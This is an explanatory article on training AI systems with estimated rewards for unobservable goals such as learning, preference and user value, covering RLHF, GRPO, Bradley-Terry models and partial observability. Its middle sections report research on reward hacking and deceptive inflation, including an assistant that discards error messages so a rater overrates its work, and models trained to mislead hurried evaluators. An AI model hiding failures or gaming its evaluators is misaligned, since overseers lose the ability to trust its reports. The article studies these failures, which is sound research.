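# Rewarding AI systems for things that cannot be observed directly

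## What does it mean to reward a system for something nobody can observe?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring its outputs rather than by showing it examples. A scoring rule assigns each output a number, called the reward, and training makes outputs with high rewards more likely. A chess program is easy to score because the rules of chess determine who won. No such rule exists for much of what people now want from AI systems. A person's satisfaction, the truth of an answer and the amount a student has learned are latent quantities, which means that nobody can observe them directly and a designer has to infer them from something else. The reward is then an estimate, and training adjusts the system to fit the errors in that estimate as well as the parts that are right.

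A homework assistant is meant to make students learn. Its designer might have two kinds of data: the ratings students leave after a session, and their answers to quiz questions they work through with the assistant open. Both should rise when students learn more, but both can also rise for other reasons. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) describes a field experiment on this in high-school mathematics. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems than students working alone, then scored 17% worse on a test of the same topic. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice success by 127% and left test scores level with those of students who had worked alone. If the designer had rewarded correct practice answers, both versions would have looked like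 large improvements. Ratings might also have been misleading, since Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used the AI were too optimistic about their learning.

That experiment is not a verdict on AI tutoring. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, point to several controlled studies in which language-model tutors did improve learning, provided the help had some pedagogical structure. The measurement problem remains, though. Of the 88 studies they coded, 10 directly measured learning in real people, and one measured either delayed retention or transfer to new material. (Many of the 88 never set out to show learning gains, so these are not failure rates.)

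The true reward, r*, is the reward the designer would give if they could measure the latent quantity exactly. The estimated reward, r̂, is the number used in its place during training.

### How training uses a reward

The system being trained is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output for a given input. For a language model, the input is a prompt and the output is an answer. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, observe that text generation fits the standard formalism of reinforcement learning, except that the reward has no natural definition. The state is the text so far, the action is the next word or word fragment, and the transition appends it to the text. Designers have to build the reward from data.

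The reward usually comes from either a reward model or a verifier. A reward model is a network trained on human or machine judgments to predict the reward of an output. These judgments are often choices between two answers, which the Bradley-Terry model turns into scores. A verifier is a program or model that marks an output as correct or incorrect, for instance by comparing a final number with an answer key or running code against tests.

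The simplest use of either leaves the policy alone. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n answers to the same prompt and the designer keeps the one with the highest r̂. Training goes further and changes the probabilities themselves. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the usual objective, which in the present notation is to maximise

average of r̂(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

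where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy in training and π₀ the policy it started from. The second term is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π₀: it is the average, over the answers π now gives, of the logarithm of their new probability divided by their old one. An answer that has become ten times as probable has a log ratio of about 2.3, so with β set to 0.1 it gives up 0.23 of its reward. As Liu and colleagues explain, without some such brake the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses of the reward model.

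Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is a widely used method for making the change. The older standard method, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect, and judges each answer against that prediction. GRPO does away with the second network. For each question it draws a group of answers (64 in DeepSeek's experiments), scores them all, and lets the group's own average serve as the expectation. Answer i then gets the advantage

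A_i = (r̂_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Suppose a verifier passes three answers out of eight. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each passing answer has an advantage of +1.29 and each failing answer has an advantage of −0.77. Training makes the passing answers more probable and the failing answers less probable, and a clipping rule limits how much any single update can gain by shifting a probability. If all eight answers receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question provides no training signal.

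DeepSeek's version kept a KL penalty, but some later recipes drop it. *AgentMath* (2025) does so to allow freer exploration, following an earlier method called DAPO. Dropping the penalty also removes one restraint on a policy trained with a flawed reward.

### Two kinds of error

The estimated reward is the true one plus whatever went wrong:

r̂ = r* + systematic error + random error

The distinction between systematic and random error comes from measurement theory in the social sciences, which *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies to language models used as judges. Systematic error depends on some property of the output or the input, such as length or format, while random error does not depend on the output once the true reward is fixed. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, illustrate random error with a survey respondent who watched three hours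 of television a day but answers "two" on one occasion and "four" on another.

The homework assistant could give a stuck student one of two replies. Reply A is a guiding question, with a true reward of 6, and Reply B is the full solution, with a true reward of 4.

*Random error.* Each rating is 3 points too high or 3 points too low, with equal probability, so A scores 9 or 3 and B scores 7 or 1. B scores higher than A one time in four, and an update based on that pair moves the system in the wrong direction. Over many ratings, the averages still approach 6 for A and 4 for B.

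In a case of systematic error, raters like worked solutions and add 3 points whenever they see one. B has a worked solution and A doesn't, so they always give A a 6 and B a 7, even though A is better. Collecting a thousand more ratings would only make the designer more confident in the wrong order.

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, so an error common to all answers to a question cancels. A grader who scores every answer 2 points too low does no damage. Only errors that differ from one answer to the next affect training.

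With a pass-or-fail reward, an error can only raise the reward of a wrong answer or lower that of a right one. The false positive rate is the share of bad outputs that earn the reward, and the false negative rate is the share of good outputs that miss it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, classifies such errors as random when they depend only on whether the answer was right. If a verifier randomly passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 20% of right ones, a right answer earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1. Right answers still earn more, but by a smaller margin than with a perfect verifier. A checker that accepts "1/2" and rejects "0.5" makes a systematic error, which a policy can learn to avoid. Systematic errors in the policy's favour are more dangerous. The survey cites language-model judges that can pass a response that is just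 a colon. Such an error is exploitable if the policy can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

### What stands in for what

The same construction appears well outside tutoring. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, worked with the example of an office-cleaning robot, which has only its own imperfect vision to tell it whether the office is clean. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, treat rewards from human feedback, AI feedback and verifiers as ways of compressing a many-sided aim into one number, with some loss in each case. Six common latent quantities look like this:

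| Latent quantity | What the designer observes | How the designer makes the estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | Which of two answers a person picks | A reward model fitted to the choices | Length, an authoritative tone and formatting raise the score, as Wang and colleagues describe |
| Satisfaction | Ratings, or whether the user seems happy with the work | An average, or a model that predicts ratings | Agreement and flattery raise the rating while the work stays the same |
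| Learning | Quiz answers and replies during a session | A model of the student's mastery, or a simulated student | Giving the solution away raises the solve rate, a trade-off that Adak and colleagues discuss |
| Correctness | A final answer, or a program's behaviour | A verifier with an answer key or tests | Right answers in odd formats fail; wrong programs pass incomplete tests |
| Factual accuracy | Annotators' verdicts of true, false or unverifiable | A vote, or a model trained on the verdicts | Annotators stumble on ambiguous claims or lack the expertise |
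| Physical state of the world | Camera images and other sensor readings | A count of the messes the robot sees | A mess out of view counts as no mess |

The rows differ in how close the designer can get to the truth with more effort. A mathematician can work through a disputed proof, and a person can walk into the office and look under the desk. For learning, the best available check is a later test without the assistant, which is slow and only samples what the student knows. Preference and satisfaction may have no single true value, since people differ and change their minds.

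### Where the error gets in

Errors arise in what the designer observes, in the labels people or programs attach to those observations, in the model fitted to those labels, and as time passes.

A quiz taken with the assistant open measures what the student and assistant can do together. If the record doesn't separate their contributions, rating it more carefully won't either. The same problem arises in mathematics, where a verifier that checks only the final answer cannot distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess. Gupta and Joshi note that if the true reward is meant to cover reasoning, a right answer reached by flawed steps is a false positive. A policy with access to the test files or the camera can also alter the observation itself.

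Labels depend partly on the people who give them. Chew and colleagues write the error in a label as the sum of the item's difficulty, the annotator's stable tendencies, and the circumstances of the moment. In their fact-checking examples, a claim that a recent study proves coffee cures depression is ambiguous enough that careful annotators make mistakes. An annotator who lacks medical knowledge mislabels a claim about vitamin D and bone fractures twice. Another labels the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth correctly once and incorrectly once, perhaps because of tiredness. Adding annotators averages out the momentary errors, and the personal ones too if the annotators' tendencies differ, but it doesn't remove the error due to the item's difficulty. Answer keys are also labels, and Gupta and Joshi report faults in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark,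 and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of judgments on single steps of mathematical solutions.

Nobody can label every output a policy might produce, so a model has to label the rest. Tutoring shows how much can depend on that model. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a tutor on a simulated student, itself a language model. After each dialogue the simulated student attempts the problem several times, and the share of correct attempts is the main part of the reward. Several language-model judges then assess the teaching, and if any of them rejects the dialogue, the reward is reduced by a penalty whose size the designer sets. No real student is involved in computing the reward. *StudentSim* (2026) finds that rewards in this field usually depend on either a model that predicts only whether the next answer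 will be correct or a prompted language model playing the student, often with the same general-purpose model as judge. A similar project, *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025), lists evaluation with real students first among its future work. Hand-written checkers are imperfect stand-ins too. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of common mathematics verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites mathematically identical to the reference answer.

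Fourth, a score can become less accurate over time. A reward model learns from the outputs of an early policy, and training then produces a different policy with different outputs. *DeepSeekMath* addresses this with an iterative variant of its training method, which retrains the reward model on new outputs mixed with 10% older data because the old reward model may no longer be sufficient. Users' behavior can change too. A quiz score that tracked students' knowledge in September may not track it in December if they have discovered that they can paste the quiz into the assistant.

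### From a robot that closes its eyes to rubrics and judges

Amodei and colleagues described the problem in 2016 under the name "partially observed goals". Most reinforcement learning at the time assumed that the system experiences its reward directly, as a game program sees its score. They pointed out that real tasks usually aim at some state of the outside world, which the system can confirm only through imperfect perception. A robot rewarded for seeing no messes can earn the reward by cleaning or by closing its eyes. In principle, a reward based only on actions and observations can always be made equivalent to the true objective. But it would have to depend on the whole history, including, for example, whether the robot has checked the kitchen since someone last walked through it, and they judged such rewards often prohibitively hard to use.

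The same paper treats the time needed to measure an outcome as a separate problem. A designer may be able to find out how happy a user would be after inspecting the work for a few hours, but not have time to do this for every training example. The designer instead uses a quicker question, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office. In practice the two problems are hard to separate, because either way the system is trained on an estimate.

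Over the following years, learned rewards became the standard method for language models. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) set the pattern of training a model to imitate human demonstrations, fitting a reward model to human comparisons, and then training the language model to score well on that reward model. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites work from 2020 that had already shown the weakness of this method, in which language models produced text that scored very highly with the learned reward but badly with human raters.

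In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's answers. The Tülu 3 training recipe gave the method its name, and DeepSeek-R1 made it popular by pairing it with GRPO. The studies that Gupta and Joshi collect do not generally support many researchers' assumption that such a program would be hard to game, though they also show that training can tolerate a good deal of harmless error. Meanwhile, developers have extended the method from mathematics and code to medicine, science and open-ended writing, where answer keys are scarce and language-model judges grade answers against rubrics. The reward can then be wrong because the criteria were badly chosen or because the judge misapplied them.

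## How are preferences inferred from comparisons, and what if the judge sees only part of the work?

Designers collect comparisons partly because most people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one, according to Liu and colleagues. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns these comparisons into scores. It assumes a particular link between a person's choices and the hidden values of the options.

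### From choices to hidden values

Let two answers, A and B, have true rewards a and b. A rater senses each value with some momentary error and picks whichever answer seems better at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a slightly lopsided bell curve), the difference between them follows a logistic distribution, and the chance that she picks A is

P(A over B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

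Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by e^a gives the second. The right-hand side is the logistic function, usually written σ(a − b). It depends only on the difference between the two rewards, equals one half when the answers are equally good, and approaches 1 as A's reward increasingly exceeds B's.

In the tutoring example, the guiding question had a true reward of 6 and the full solution had 4. Suppose a third reply, the bare final answer, has a true reward of 3. Raters who follow the model prefer the guiding question to the full solution 88.1% of the time, the full solution to the bare answer 73.1% of the time, and the guiding question to the bare answer 95.3% of the time.

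The designer sees only these percentages and has to infer the rewards from them. Taking the logarithm of the odds reverses the logistic function, which gives gaps of ln(0.881/0.119) = 2.0 and ln(0.731/0.269) = 1.0. If the designer sets the bare answer at 0, the full solution comes out at 1 and the guiding question at 3. The designer can check the model against the remaining percentage, which should be 95.3% for a gap of 3. All three estimates are 3 below the true rewards, and the designer could not discover this from any further comparison.

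The missing constant does not matter, even if it differs from prompt to prompt, because a policy only has to choose among answers to the same prompt.

With finite data the differences are uncertain too. If 88 of 100 comparisons favour the guiding question, the estimated gap is 1.99 with a standard error of about 0.31. With 10,000 comparisons the standard error falls to about 0.03. Real datasets rarely have 100 comparisons of the same two answers, so designers fit one function to all prompts at once. As Liu and colleagues set it out, they choose the r̂ that maximises the average of

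ln σ(r̂(x, preferred answer) − r̂(x, rejected answer))

In the simplest version, r̂ is a weighted sum of features that a language model extracts from the prompt and answer. Logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features estimates the weights. If a feature has the same value for both answers in every pair, its difference is always zero, so the comparisons give no information about its weight.

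When a task takes several steps, the rater compares whole sequences of events. The sum of the rewards along a sequence is its return. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts from a result by Skalse and colleagues (2023). If the rater sees everything and chooses by the Bradley-Terry rule, unlimited comparisons determine the return of every possible sequence up to one additive constant. As above, the logistic function is invertible, so each choice probability gives a difference in returns. The rewards of individual steps may remain undetermined, but this doesn't matter for training because the best policy depends only on the returns.

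The model estimates the size of a preference from how inconsistent the choices are. If every rater prefers A every time, the odds are infinite and no finite gap between the two scores fits, so in practice the designer has to penalise large scores. Unanimous preferences for a better-placed comma and for a life-saving warning would look the same in the data. Inconsistency is a reasonable guide to size when one person's judgment wavers, but a poor one when different people want different things.

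### Raters who differ in ways the data do not record

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. Its example is a chatbot that helps American high-school students apply to college. The company asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This change helps most users slightly but deprives poorer students of information they need to work out how to pay for college.

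Inferring preferences from comparisons can go wrong because a comparison doesn't record how strongly a user prefers one option. Suppose 80% of users gain 1 from essay advice and nothing from grant information, while the other 20% gain nothing from essay advice and 10 from grant information. The average benefit is 0.8 for essay advice and 2 for grant information. But 80% of comparisons favour essay advice, so the Bradley-Terry model scores it higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39.

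Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that least-squares regression on people's numerical ratings of utility converges to the average utility, even when there is hidden context. But people would have to report their utilities on a common scale, which is a lot to ask.

The main theorem in *Distributional Preference Learning* is that Bradley-Terry learning ranks alternatives by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. This is the average probability that raters prefer an alternative to each of the other alternatives. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Answer A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, so its average is 60%. Answer B wins only 40% of its comparisons with A but always beats C, so its average is 70%. B therefore gets the highest learned reward, although most raters prefer A.

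The majority can make A win by lying. If the 60% claim to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40% and C's rises to 50%, so A wins with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues use results from social choice theory to conclude that annotators can have an incentive to misreport their preferences to influence the model.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between uniformly random pairs and a reward model that can give each alternative any value. Real reward models are neural networks fitted to a limited and uneven set of pairs, so the Borda count probably describes their general tendency better than it predicts any particular ranking. The hidden context can be the instruction a rater was following as well as a person's identity. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, for example, combines comparisons in which raters looked for helpfulness with comparisons in which they looked for harmlessness, but a reward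 model trained on the combined data does not receive each rater's instruction.

Siththaranjan and colleagues address this by estimating a distribution of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide distribution suggests that something not recorded in the data is influencing the choices. On the HH-RLHF data, the method found the conflict between the two instructions without labels. Penalizing answers with wide distributions also greatly reduced how often the reward model preferred "jailbroken" responses, which a chatbot gives when a user has gotten around its safety training. The method helps a designer find the answers that divide raters, but someone still has to decide whose preference should count.

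### A judge who sees only part of the work

In the Pell Grant example, the rater has information that the reward model lacks. It is at least as common for the rater to lack information about what the policy did or what inputs it received. In a 2017 experiment, human evaluators watched a simulated robot hand through a camera and approved when it seemed to grasp a ball, though the hand was only hovering between the ball and the camera. An assistant today may run dozens of commands and read many web pages before it produces the short summary that a user gives a thumbs-up.

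Lang and colleagues change only what the rater sees. They keep the rest of the Bradley-Terry account, including the assumption of a single rater whose values never change.

1. The policy produces a sequence of states, s. The rater sees only an observation of it, o, such as a log file. Several different sequences can produce the same log.
2. The rater forms a belief, B(s | o), which gives a probability to each sequence that could lie behind the log.
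3. She values the log at the average return under that belief, V(o) = Σ B(s | o) · G(s), where G(s) is the true return of sequence s.
4. She prefers log o to log o′ with probability σ(β(V(o) − V(o′))), where β sets how consistent she is.
5. The learning algorithm treats her choices as if she had seen everything. It therefore assigns to each sequence the value of its log, G_obs(s) = V(O(s)), where O(s) is the log that s produces.
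6. Reinforcement learning maximises the policy's average G_obs, which Lang and colleagues write as J_obs. The designer wanted it to maximise the average true return, J.

Training therefore selects the policy whose work looks best to the rater. The belief in step 2 can be any probability distribution, so this can go wrong even if she forms hers as a careful statistician would, from past experience. The one exception is when she knows exactly which policy produced the log and reasons perfectly about its environment. J_obs then equals J, and she could judge correctly without the log by working out what that policy achieves on average. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and in training she would have to keep up with every change in the policy.

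#### Two ways to look better than the best policy

For each sequence, the rater's error is an overestimate or an underestimate:

overestimation error: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))
underestimation error: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

A policy's overestimation and underestimation errors are the averages of those errors over the sequences it produces. Lang and colleagues use them to define two failures relative to a reference policy, which here is a truly optimal policy.

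A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its overestimation error and its J_obs are both higher than the reference policy's. Such a policy looks better partly because the rater is more mistaken about it. The definition doesn't require intent, only that training rewarded the false belief.

*Overjustification* means that a policy's underestimation error and true return, J, are both lower than the reference policy's. The policy gives up true return to inform the rater about its good work. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who has one hour a week with a supervisor. Fifteen minutes would be enough to explain last week's work, which would leave time to plan the next steps. A student who spends the full hour on last week's work leaves the supervisor better informed but gets less out of the meeting.

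They prove that at least one of these failures must occur under three conditions. The observations must be deterministic, meaning that each state always produces the same observation. The policy that training selects must maximise J_obs without being truly optimal. The truly optimal policy it is compared with must not maximise J_obs.

The proof uses the fact that, for any policy, J_obs − J equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error. Moving from the truly optimal policy to the selected one raises J_obs and lowers J, so the difference grows. The overestimation error must therefore have gone up, the underestimation error must have gone down, or both. A rise in overestimation error together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a fall in underestimation error together with the lower J is overjustification.

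The result also covers direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It does not apply when the best-looking policy is also the best one, and training can still find the best policy when a rater misjudges a policy. Lang and colleagues give examples of optimal policies that are worse than they seem and suboptimal policies that are better than they seem.

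When answers are either right or wrong and the rater is always certain, an overestimate means accepting a wrong answer (a false positive) and an underestimate means rejecting a right one (a false negative). If training raises the approval rate while the share of right answers stays the same, the rater must be accepting more wrong answers or rejecting fewer right ones. Lang and colleagues cite experiments by Wen and others (2024), *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, in which evaluators had limited time to check a language model's work. In some settings, training made the answers more convincing but not more correct, and the false positive rate rose. These experiments match the theory only partly, because more time would help a hurried evaluator but not one whose log is missing a line.

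### The silent installation

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an assistant installs a graphics driver and can then stop, try to install CUDA (Nvidia's software for running general computations on its graphics cards) with normal logging, or try to install it with a command that discards error messages. The rater sees only the log. She dislikes hidden errors, so a hidden failure carries an extra penalty r.

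| What happens after the driver is installed | What the log shows about CUDA | True return |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant stops | Nothing | 1 |
| CUDA installs, with either command | A success message | 11 |
| CUDA fails with normal logging | An error message | −4 |
| CUDA fails with errors discarded | Nothing | −4 − r |

Stopping and failing silently leave the same log. Let h be the rater's suspicion, meaning the probability she gives to a hidden failure when the log contains nothing about CUDA. She then values silence at 1 − h(5 + r). A visible failure is worth −4. Silence looks better than a visible failure whenever 1 − h(5 + r) is greater than −4, which is the same as

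h < 5 / (5 + r)

Below this threshold, training selects the command that hides errors. If r is 1, the threshold is 5/6, so the rater must be more than 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure before training favors honest logging. If r is 5, being just over 50% sure is enough.

Suppose the installation succeeds half the time, r is 1 and h is 0.5. Normal logging has an average return of 3.5, which the rater estimates correctly. Hiding errors has a true average return of 3.0, because half the attempts end in a silent failure worth −5. The rater values those silences at −2, so she estimates the average at 4.5, an overestimation error of 1.5. Training therefore selects the policy that hides errors. Lang and colleagues varied the penalty and the suspicion in simulation and found that the learned behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicts.

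A more suspicious rater can cause the opposite failure, called overjustification. Suppose that in the same example CUDA now installs only 10% of the time. The best policy is to stop after the driver, for a return of 1. A rater with h at 0.9 values the resulting silence at −4.4, because she is nearly certain that it conceals a failure. Trying CUDA with normal logging returns −2.5 on average, and she values it correctly, so training selects the attempt. The installation will probably fail, and the only benefit of trying is that the rater can see the assistant isn't hiding a failure.

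No level of suspicion gives the right policy when the chance of success is above zero but below one third. Stopping always produces silence, while trying with errors discarded produces the same silence when it fails and an impressive success message when it works, so trying always looks better.

### What if the designer models the judge's view?

Part of the problem is that in step 5 the algorithm assumes the rater saw everything, when she saw only part of the work. If the designer knew the rater's beliefs, the algorithm could look for returns that explain her choices given what she saw. Lang and colleagues tried this on the CUDA task and on a second task, in which an assistant installs the programming language Python and may then install NumPy, a numerical library.

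In the NumPy task, normal logging records only errors, so a successful installation leaves nothing in the log. A "verbose" option prints proof of success, but in a long log that the rater would rather not read. The result now depends on the rater's trust, which is the probability she assigns to a successful installation with normal logging when she sees nothing about NumPy. With a 50% success rate and a penalty of 1 for the long log, the naive method learns to skip NumPy and let the rater assume success if her trust is above 0.3, and to print the long log if it is below. Simulations mostly matched this prediction too, except in four settings where the assistant still used the verbose option although the theory predicted it would skip the installation.

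Lang and colleagues compared the two learning methods in four cases, all with a penalty of 1:

| Task and rater | Best action | Naive method | Method that models the rater's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% success, suspicion 0.5 | Install with normal logging | Install with errors discarded | Install with errors discarded |
| CUDA, 10% success, suspicion 0.9 | Stop after the driver | Install with normal logging | Stop after the driver |
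| NumPy, 50% success, trust 0.9 | Install with normal logging | Stop after Python | Install with normal logging |
| NumPy, 50% success, trust 0.1 | Install with normal logging | Install with verbose logging | Install with normal logging |

The naive method failed in all four cases, and modelling the rater's view gave the best action in three. The rater was simulated. The algorithm was given the rater's exact beliefs, and training used exact choice probabilities instead of a sample of choices. Ten training runs gave the same policy each time. Noise or a shortage of data therefore can't explain the one case where modelling the rater's view failed.

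This happens because CUDA produces the same success message whether or not the assistant discarded errors, so the rater's choices depend only on a weighted average of the rewards for the two kinds of success. Suppose she considers them equally likely and the true reward for each is 10, which makes the average 10. Rewards of 0 for success with normal logging and 20 for success with errors discarded also average 10, so a rater with those values would make exactly the same choices in every comparison. Under those rewards, with a 50% chance of success, discarding errors has an average return of 8 and normal logging has −1.5. An algorithm that infers those rewards will train the assistant to hide its errors, even though it has modelled the rater perfectly.

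Lang and colleagues prove a general version. If we know the rater's belief model, unlimited comparisons determine the returns up to a constant and what they call the ambiguity. The ambiguity consists of the changes to the returns that some assignment of rewards to states could produce and that average to zero, under the rater's beliefs, for every log she could see. If the rater sees everything, no ambiguity remains, and comparisons determine the returns up to a constant alone, as in the earlier result.

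It also vanishes in the NumPy task, where only quiet success and stopping after Python share a log. The return from stopping is the sum of rewards for states that also appear in other sequences. Each of those sequences has its own log, so comparisons among them determine the return from stopping. We can then work out the value of a quiet success from how the rater values silence.

The ambiguity remains in the CUDA case where the method succeeded, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck. So the theory guarantees two of the three good results. They also construct a case in which some of the returns compatible with the feedback lead to worse policies than the naive method does. Modelling the rater therefore doesn't always improve the result, at least without a further rule for choosing among the compatible returns.

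The larger practical obstacle is probably the belief model. Beliefs differ between people, and nobody holds a probability distribution over every state of a complex computer system. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what raters expect about the few features that matter to the reward. They prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes at most a proportional error in the inferred returns, though the constant of proportionality depends on the task. They also mention the option of avoiding belief models and combining a few expensive evaluations that show everything with many cheap ones that don't.

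### When the learner also has to guess the state

Lang and colleagues assume that the policy can see the full state even though the rater can't. A tutoring system can't see its student's full state. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a learner that has to infer the state from what it observes and then learn a reward from comparisons.

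The learner keeps its own belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. After each turn, it predicts how the state may have changed, then reweights the possibilities by how well they explain the new observation. Both calculations use a model of the environment estimated from data, so both contain errors. The learner then uses its beliefs to compute the features of each conversation and fits a Bradley-Terry model to the comparisons. Errors in the environment model therefore cause errors in the beliefs, then in the features, and finally in the reward.

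Zolnouri and Cayci first prove that the average belief error stays bounded over a long conversation if α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) is less than 1. Here κ_P measures how much the system forgets its past. It is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two current states under the same action. Similarly, κ_Φ is the smallest overlap between the observation distributions of any two states. If some pair of states produces entirely different observations, κ_Φ is 0, and κ_P must be above 0.75 to meet the condition. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that the condition can be conservative for systems that forget slowly. A student's knowledge is probably one of these systems, since a student who understands fractions today and one who doesn't will usually still differ tomorrow. Errors might stay bounded even when the condition fails, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

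The result for reward learning is an upper bound on the error in the learned reward weights. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

√d / (ρ√N) + T·b·ε / √ζ + m·√ζ

N is the number of comparisons, d is the number of features, and ρ measures how much each choice reveals. T is the number of turns, b is the largest possible size of the features, and m is the largest allowed size of the weights. ε is the average error in the beliefs, measured as the share of probability assigned to the wrong states. ζ is a constant that keeps the mathematics stable when some features hardly vary.

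More comparisons shrink only the first term. With the value of ζ that the proof uses, the other two terms grow roughly with the square root of ε, so cutting the belief error from 0.20 to 0.05 about halves them. The number of comparisons needed to bring the first term down to their level is roughly proportional to 1/ε. After that, better beliefs lower the bound more than further comparisons do. (A bound is a ceiling, so the actual error may be much smaller.)

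Zolnouri and Cayci tested this on synthetic data with 20 states, 5 features and 10 turns. They perturbed the features directly to match belief errors between 0.05 and 0.30, instead of calculating beliefs. Simulated raters chose according to the correct features, while the learner fitted its reward to the perturbed ones, using between 10 and 50,000 comparisons. Across 100 trials per setting, the median error fell as comparisons increased, stayed below the theoretical bound, and generally rose with the belief error.

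The effect of belief error in that experiment is hard to judge because Zolnouri and Cayci measure reward error on a scale that includes ζ, which they set according to the belief error. In their setup, ζ rises from about 0.9 at a belief error of 0.05 to about 6.6 at 0.30, so the same mistake in the weights can count up to 2.7 times as much at the higher level. They also report the ordinary distance between the true and learned weights, which avoids this problem. On that measure, larger belief errors still tended to make the reward harder to learn, but the curves for different belief errors sometimes crossed.

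The bound also assumes that raters choose according to correct beliefs about the state, as a fully informed observer of the conversation would. A person who sees only the log of an assistant's work doesn't meet that assumption. Her mistaken beliefs would distort the comparisons, in addition to the learner's mistaken beliefs distorting the features. Collecting more comparisons would not correct either problem.

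## How is a person's benefit inferred from behaviour, surveys and early outcomes?

Most systems in daily use have no one making comparisons, only a log of what people did. A click or a reply is some evidence that an item was worth a person's time, but people also click to find out what an item is, and reply because it made them angry. Platforms usually add these signals together using weights chosen by hand. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) tried instead to derive the weights from data on Twitter notifications.

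### An anchor at Twitter

Milli and colleagues treat value as a hidden variable, V, which is 1 if the user values a notification and 0 if not. The log contains clicks, replies, favourites and how long a user lingers on a tweet, but not V. More data would show more precisely which signals occur together, but not whether value is the reason, since boredom or habit could produce a similar pattern. The designer therefore has to choose an observed signal, called an anchor, and assume how it relates to V. Milli and colleagues chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value. They rejected favourites as an anchor for V = 1 because people also favourite tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation.

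The method makes three assumptions about the anchor:

1. Whatever else the user did, the chance of pressing the button differs between notifications with value and notifications without it.
2. Pressing the button does not influence the other recorded behaviours. It is usually the last thing a user does with an item.
3. Once a user has pressed the button, the behaviours that led up to it give no further information about value.

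Suppose Twitter sends 1,000 notifications and half of them have value, which is also the starting probability that Milli and colleagues used. Users press "See less often" on 50. By assumption, all 50 are among the 500 without value, so users press the button on 10% of worthless notifications and on none of the valuable ones. Users click on 300 notifications and press the button on 12 of those. Let u be the number of clicked notifications without value and v the number with value. Then

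clicked, button not pressed: 288 = 0.9u + 1.0v
clicked, button pressed: 12 = 0.1u + 0.0v

The second line gives u = 120 and the first then gives v = 180, so a clicked notification has a 0.6 probability of value. In this method, called the matrix adjustment, the four coefficients form a two-by-two matrix whose inverse converts counts of button presses into counts of value. The first assumption guarantees that the inverse exists. If users pressed the button equally often on both kinds of notification, the two columns would be identical and the equations would have no unique solution.

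The calculation assumes that users press the button on 10% of worthless notifications, whether or not they have clicked. But people often click first, because they need to see the tweet before they can reject it. Suppose they press the button on 20% of the worthless notifications they click. The log then contains 24 presses among the 300 clicks. A designer who still uses 10% concludes that 240 of the clicked notifications had no value and 60 did, so the estimated probability that a clicked notification had value falls from 0.6 to 0.2. With 40 presses, the same mistake would give 400 worthless notifications among 300 clicks, and so a negative probability of value.

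Milli and colleagues faced both problems. They fitted three models to three days of data from millions of users. Each model was a Bayesian network, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the second may depend on the first. The first model treated all signals as independent once value is fixed. The second included the obvious dependencies. The full model added two arrows to "See less often", one from clicking a notification and one from opening it on the phone's home screen.

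| Behaviour | Probability of value, independent signals | Two arrows missing | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 0 | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Watch the video | 0 | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Reply | 0.358 | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Favourite | 0.579 | 0.672 | 0.949 |
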